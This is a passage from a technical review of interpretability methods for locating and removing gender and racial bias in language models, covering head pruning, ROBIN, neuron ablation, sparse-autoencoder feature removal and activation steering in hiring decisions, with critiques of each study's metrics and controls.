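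The study has better controls than most. The researchers ranked the heads on some of the prompts and tested the pruning on others. Pruning random heads often made the model collapse, but this is weak evidence about bias because the random sets could include essential heads. Pruning the heads that matter least for perplexity, regardless of their effect on bias, is a fairer comparison. That kept text quality higher but did not reduce bias consistently, so the bias ranking did help. Pruning by bias alone usually reduced bias more, but often raised perplexity to unacceptable levels.

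It is less clear that the pruned heads carried stereotypes. Zayed and colleagues measured bias by prompting the model with sentences about different groups and scoring how toxic the continuations were:

bias = Σ over groups |average toxicity − toxicity for this group|

If the continuations have a toxicity score of 0.6 for one group and 0.8 for another, the bias is 0.2. Halving both scores halves the bias, although the second group's score is still a third higher than the first's. Removing heads that make text toxic in general would therefore count as reducing bias. This could explain why pruning for gender bias in three small models also lowered bias about race, nationality and sexual orientation. In GPT-2, one head was among the most harmful for all five kinds of bias tested.

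Deleting a head also removes everything else that it does. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, proposes to remove only a small part of each head's output, in a method called ROBIN. It has two stages:

1. It scores each head by the size of the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the head's attention weights, on WinoBias sentences and their copies with the pronouns swapped. The 20 heads with the highest scores go on to the next stage.
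2. For each selected head, it records how the output changes when the pronoun changes, over up to 400 sentence pairs. It finds the four directions that account for most of these changes, and removes them from the head's output in every later run.

If x is the head's output and the rows of V are the four directions, the new output is

x′ = x − VᵀVx

Suppose a head's output is (3, 1) and swapping "he" for "she" changes only the first number. Zeroing the head gives (0, 0), while ROBIN, when it removes one direction, gives (0, 1), which preserves whatever else the head does through the second number.

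The table compares ROBIN with zeroing 20 heads ranked by average gradient. The bias metric is the average absolute difference between the probabilities of the two pronouns, in percentage points. Lower is better in every column, but perplexities are not comparable between BERT and GPT-2 models.

| Model | Gap, original | Gap, zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
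|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |

ROBIN reduced the gap about as much as zeroing heads did in three of the four models, and somewhat less in DistilGPT-2. It raised perplexity by at most 7.2%, while zeroing more than doubled it in DistilGPT-2. The two methods ranked the heads slightly differently, but their top 20s shared at least 15 heads, so the difference in perplexity comes mostly from how each method changes the heads.

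This is good evidence that removing part of a head does less harm than removing all of it. Jahan reports no comparison with random heads, however, so it is not evidence that choosing these particular heads matters. The ranking is also a doubtful guide to bias, because it averages the gradients for the two versions of a sentence instead of comparing them. A head that the model needs to predict any pronoun will therefore rank high, whether or not it makes one gender more likely.

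The bias metric also has the same weakness as the one Cai and colleagues used, in that the gap shrinks if both pronouns become less likely. And Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and measure the result, which Jahan acknowledges as a source of bias in the evaluation. On StereoSet, which Jahan did not use to choose the heads, the average stereotype score (50 means no preference) rose slightly in all four models, for example from 60.2 to 61.7 in GPT-2. Jahan treats StereoSet as secondary because the scores for particular categories moved in both directions, but it was the study's only independent measure of bias, and it showed no improvement.

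### Neurons that a classifier needs and the model does not

Smaller units than heads might separate bias from other functions more cleanly. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, looked for neurons that respond to stereotypes in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B, using sentences from StereoSet such as "The Hispanic is usually dirty", its anti-stereotypical version with "clean" and a meaningless one with "paper". (The neurons are again single numbers in the outputs of heads and MLP layers or in the token vectors.)

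The first experiment, on GPT-2 Small, divided each neuron's activation on the stereotypical word by its activation on each of the other two words and averaged the two ratios. Some averages exceeded 700,000, but these don't necessarily indicate extreme specialisation, because a ratio also becomes enormous when its denominator is close to zero, which can happen in any neuron. Setting the top 100 neurons of each type to zero, one at a time, changed the log-likelihood of the stereotypical sentences by only 0.01 to 0.03% on average. Between 41 and 51% of the ablations made the stereotype more likely.

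The second experiment used a probe that compares the attention-head activations for two sentences and predicts which sentence is stereotypical. Its accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza used Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over many random orders of adding components, to estimate how much each head contributed to this accuracy, then did the same for the neurons inside the top 10% of heads. Removing about 5% of neurons was enough to reduce the probe's accuracy to chance, far fewer than were needed when D'Souza removed neurons at random.

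The models themselves hardly changed when D'Souza ablated the same neurons. The average StereoSet score fell from 58.2 to 57.7 in Llama and from 56.0 to 55.9 in GPT-2. The models' preference for meaningful sentences over meaningless ones also stayed almost the same, as expected from an intervention with so little effect. D'Souza did not repeat this test with random neurons, so ablating other neurons might have produced the same small improvement in Llama.

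D'Souza's explanation is redundancy. If the stereotype corresponds to a direction in the residual stream that many neurons support, removing a few hundred of them weakens the signal without eliminating it. A simpler explanation is that the probe learned something the model doesn't use to choose between sentences. In GPT-2, a probe on the token vectors alone, before any layer has run, was also 73% accurate. The two sentences in a pair contain different words, so a probe can do well by learning that words like "dirty" tend to be part of stereotypes. In addition, the neurons used by the original probe respond after the model has read the word, while the model's preference for "dirty" depends on what it predicted before reading it.

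Either way, the thesis is a clear example of a location that seems precise by one test but is useless for removing bias. D'Souza concludes that a "bias circuit" can be localised, but the ablations don't support this.

### Removing features by their meaning

A neuron or head can respond to several unrelated things, so removing it has side effects. One way to avoid this is to use sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions are called features, and many respond to something a person can recognise, such as words about nursing. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) builds circuits from features instead of heads and MLP layers, and uses one to remove a classifier's reliance on gender.

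The test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the training set is deliberately ambiguous, because every professor in it is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on a language model's activations can therefore fit the labels by recognising either profession or gender. The final test uses a balanced set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

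The procedure, called SHIFT, finds the features that affect the classifier's answers. A person then reads text that activates each feature and decides whether the feature is irrelevant to the task. In the published circuit, one feature from an attention layer responds to female-related words in women's biographies, and the researchers ablated it. Another responds to "nurse" and "RN", so they judged it relevant to the profession.

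The female-words feature and the nursing feature both push the classifier towards "nurse", so ablating a whole head or layer that carries both would remove the useful nursing feature along with the biased one. The repair requires knowing what each feature responds to, which matters much more than the layer in which it occurs.

Finding exactly the right set of features also seems unnecessary. *Scalable Circuit Learning* introduces a faster search called CircuitLasso and compares it with SHIFT on three language models. CircuitLasso selects fewer features, yet the classifier recognises professions about as well. Gender leakage stays near 50%, which means gender influences the answers about as much as it would by chance. Accuracy for the worst-served group, such as male nurses, is at least as high as with the strongest realistic alternative. These measures show more than perplexity alone would,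 because they cover both the unwanted influence of gender and the ability to recognise professions.

Features don't capture everything in an activation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) builds such circuits for a classifier on the small model Pythia-70M and includes error terms for whatever its autoencoders miss. Some of these terms affect the classifier's answer. If part of the gender signal is in an error term, no one can recognise it by reading examples, and removing the labelled features will leave it in place.

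This repair also solves an easier problem than the one in the nurse sentence. The classifier learned to use gender because the researchers had made its training set misleading, and they know that gender is irrelevant to the correct answer. The experiment doesn't test whether removing features would stop a language model from writing "she" after "The nurse said that".

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

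Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed demographic information without looking for heads, edges or features. They asked language models to decide whether job candidates should get an interview. The résumés differed only in the candidates' names, which suggested a race and gender, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

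These instructions worked in simple prompts. But when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. This happened in both open models and commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet.

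To remove them in the open models, Karvonen and Marks made the same change at every layer. They first computed the average activation for each of two groups, such as men and women, over all words in a set of synthetic decision prompts. Dividing the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of each coordinate, and then scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction u. If r₊ and r₋ are the two averages, the midpoint along this direction is

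b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

and every activation v becomes

v′ = v + (b − v · u) u

If women average 3 along the direction and men average 1, every candidate gets the value 2. Setting the value to 0 would put everyone below both groups' averages. In preliminary tests, this simpler method badly damaged some models and left Google's Gemma-3 unable to give valid answers.

After the change, differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 0.5% in Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1 to 3.7% in the Gemma-3 models. In settings without bias, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8%, so the models had not started to accept or reject everyone.

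The researchers found the directions using synthetic prompts, and the directions still worked on real résumés. Because this tested them on a different kind of text, it is stronger evidence than most of the other repairs offer. In another test, the researchers removed names and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. Removing the race direction reduced this bias too. Karvonen and Marks point out that the universities also differ in prestige, but a direction derived from statements about race would be unlikely to remove an effect of prestige alone.

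For comparison, they cite Nguyen and Tan, who searched two smaller models for a subspace that encodes racial bias, using a trained method related to the one that Trinley and colleagues applied to pronouns. Erasing that subspace roughly halved the bias, but the effect did not generalise well to other prompt templates. A simple average difference, removed everywhere, therefore generalised better than a subspace trained to isolate the bias, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models and tasks differ.

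The most convincing repair of a language model's own decisions needed a direction but didn't require locating the bias within the network. Changing every layer also avoids the problem of redundancy, where a later component restores the signal from a copy that the intervention missed. This method requires much less understanding of the model than finding a circuit does, and it did far less damage than patching along bias edges did in the study by Prama and colleagues.

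This approach suits hiring because race and gender should not influence the decision, so one can remove all information about them. But Chintam and colleagues object that one would rarely want to remove gender from every word of the input. After such a change, a model completing "The woman said that" may no longer have a reason to prefer "she". Removing the stereotype about nurses while keeping the gender of "woman" would require an intervention that distinguishes the two. Locating them more precisely could help, provided that the model processes them in different places.
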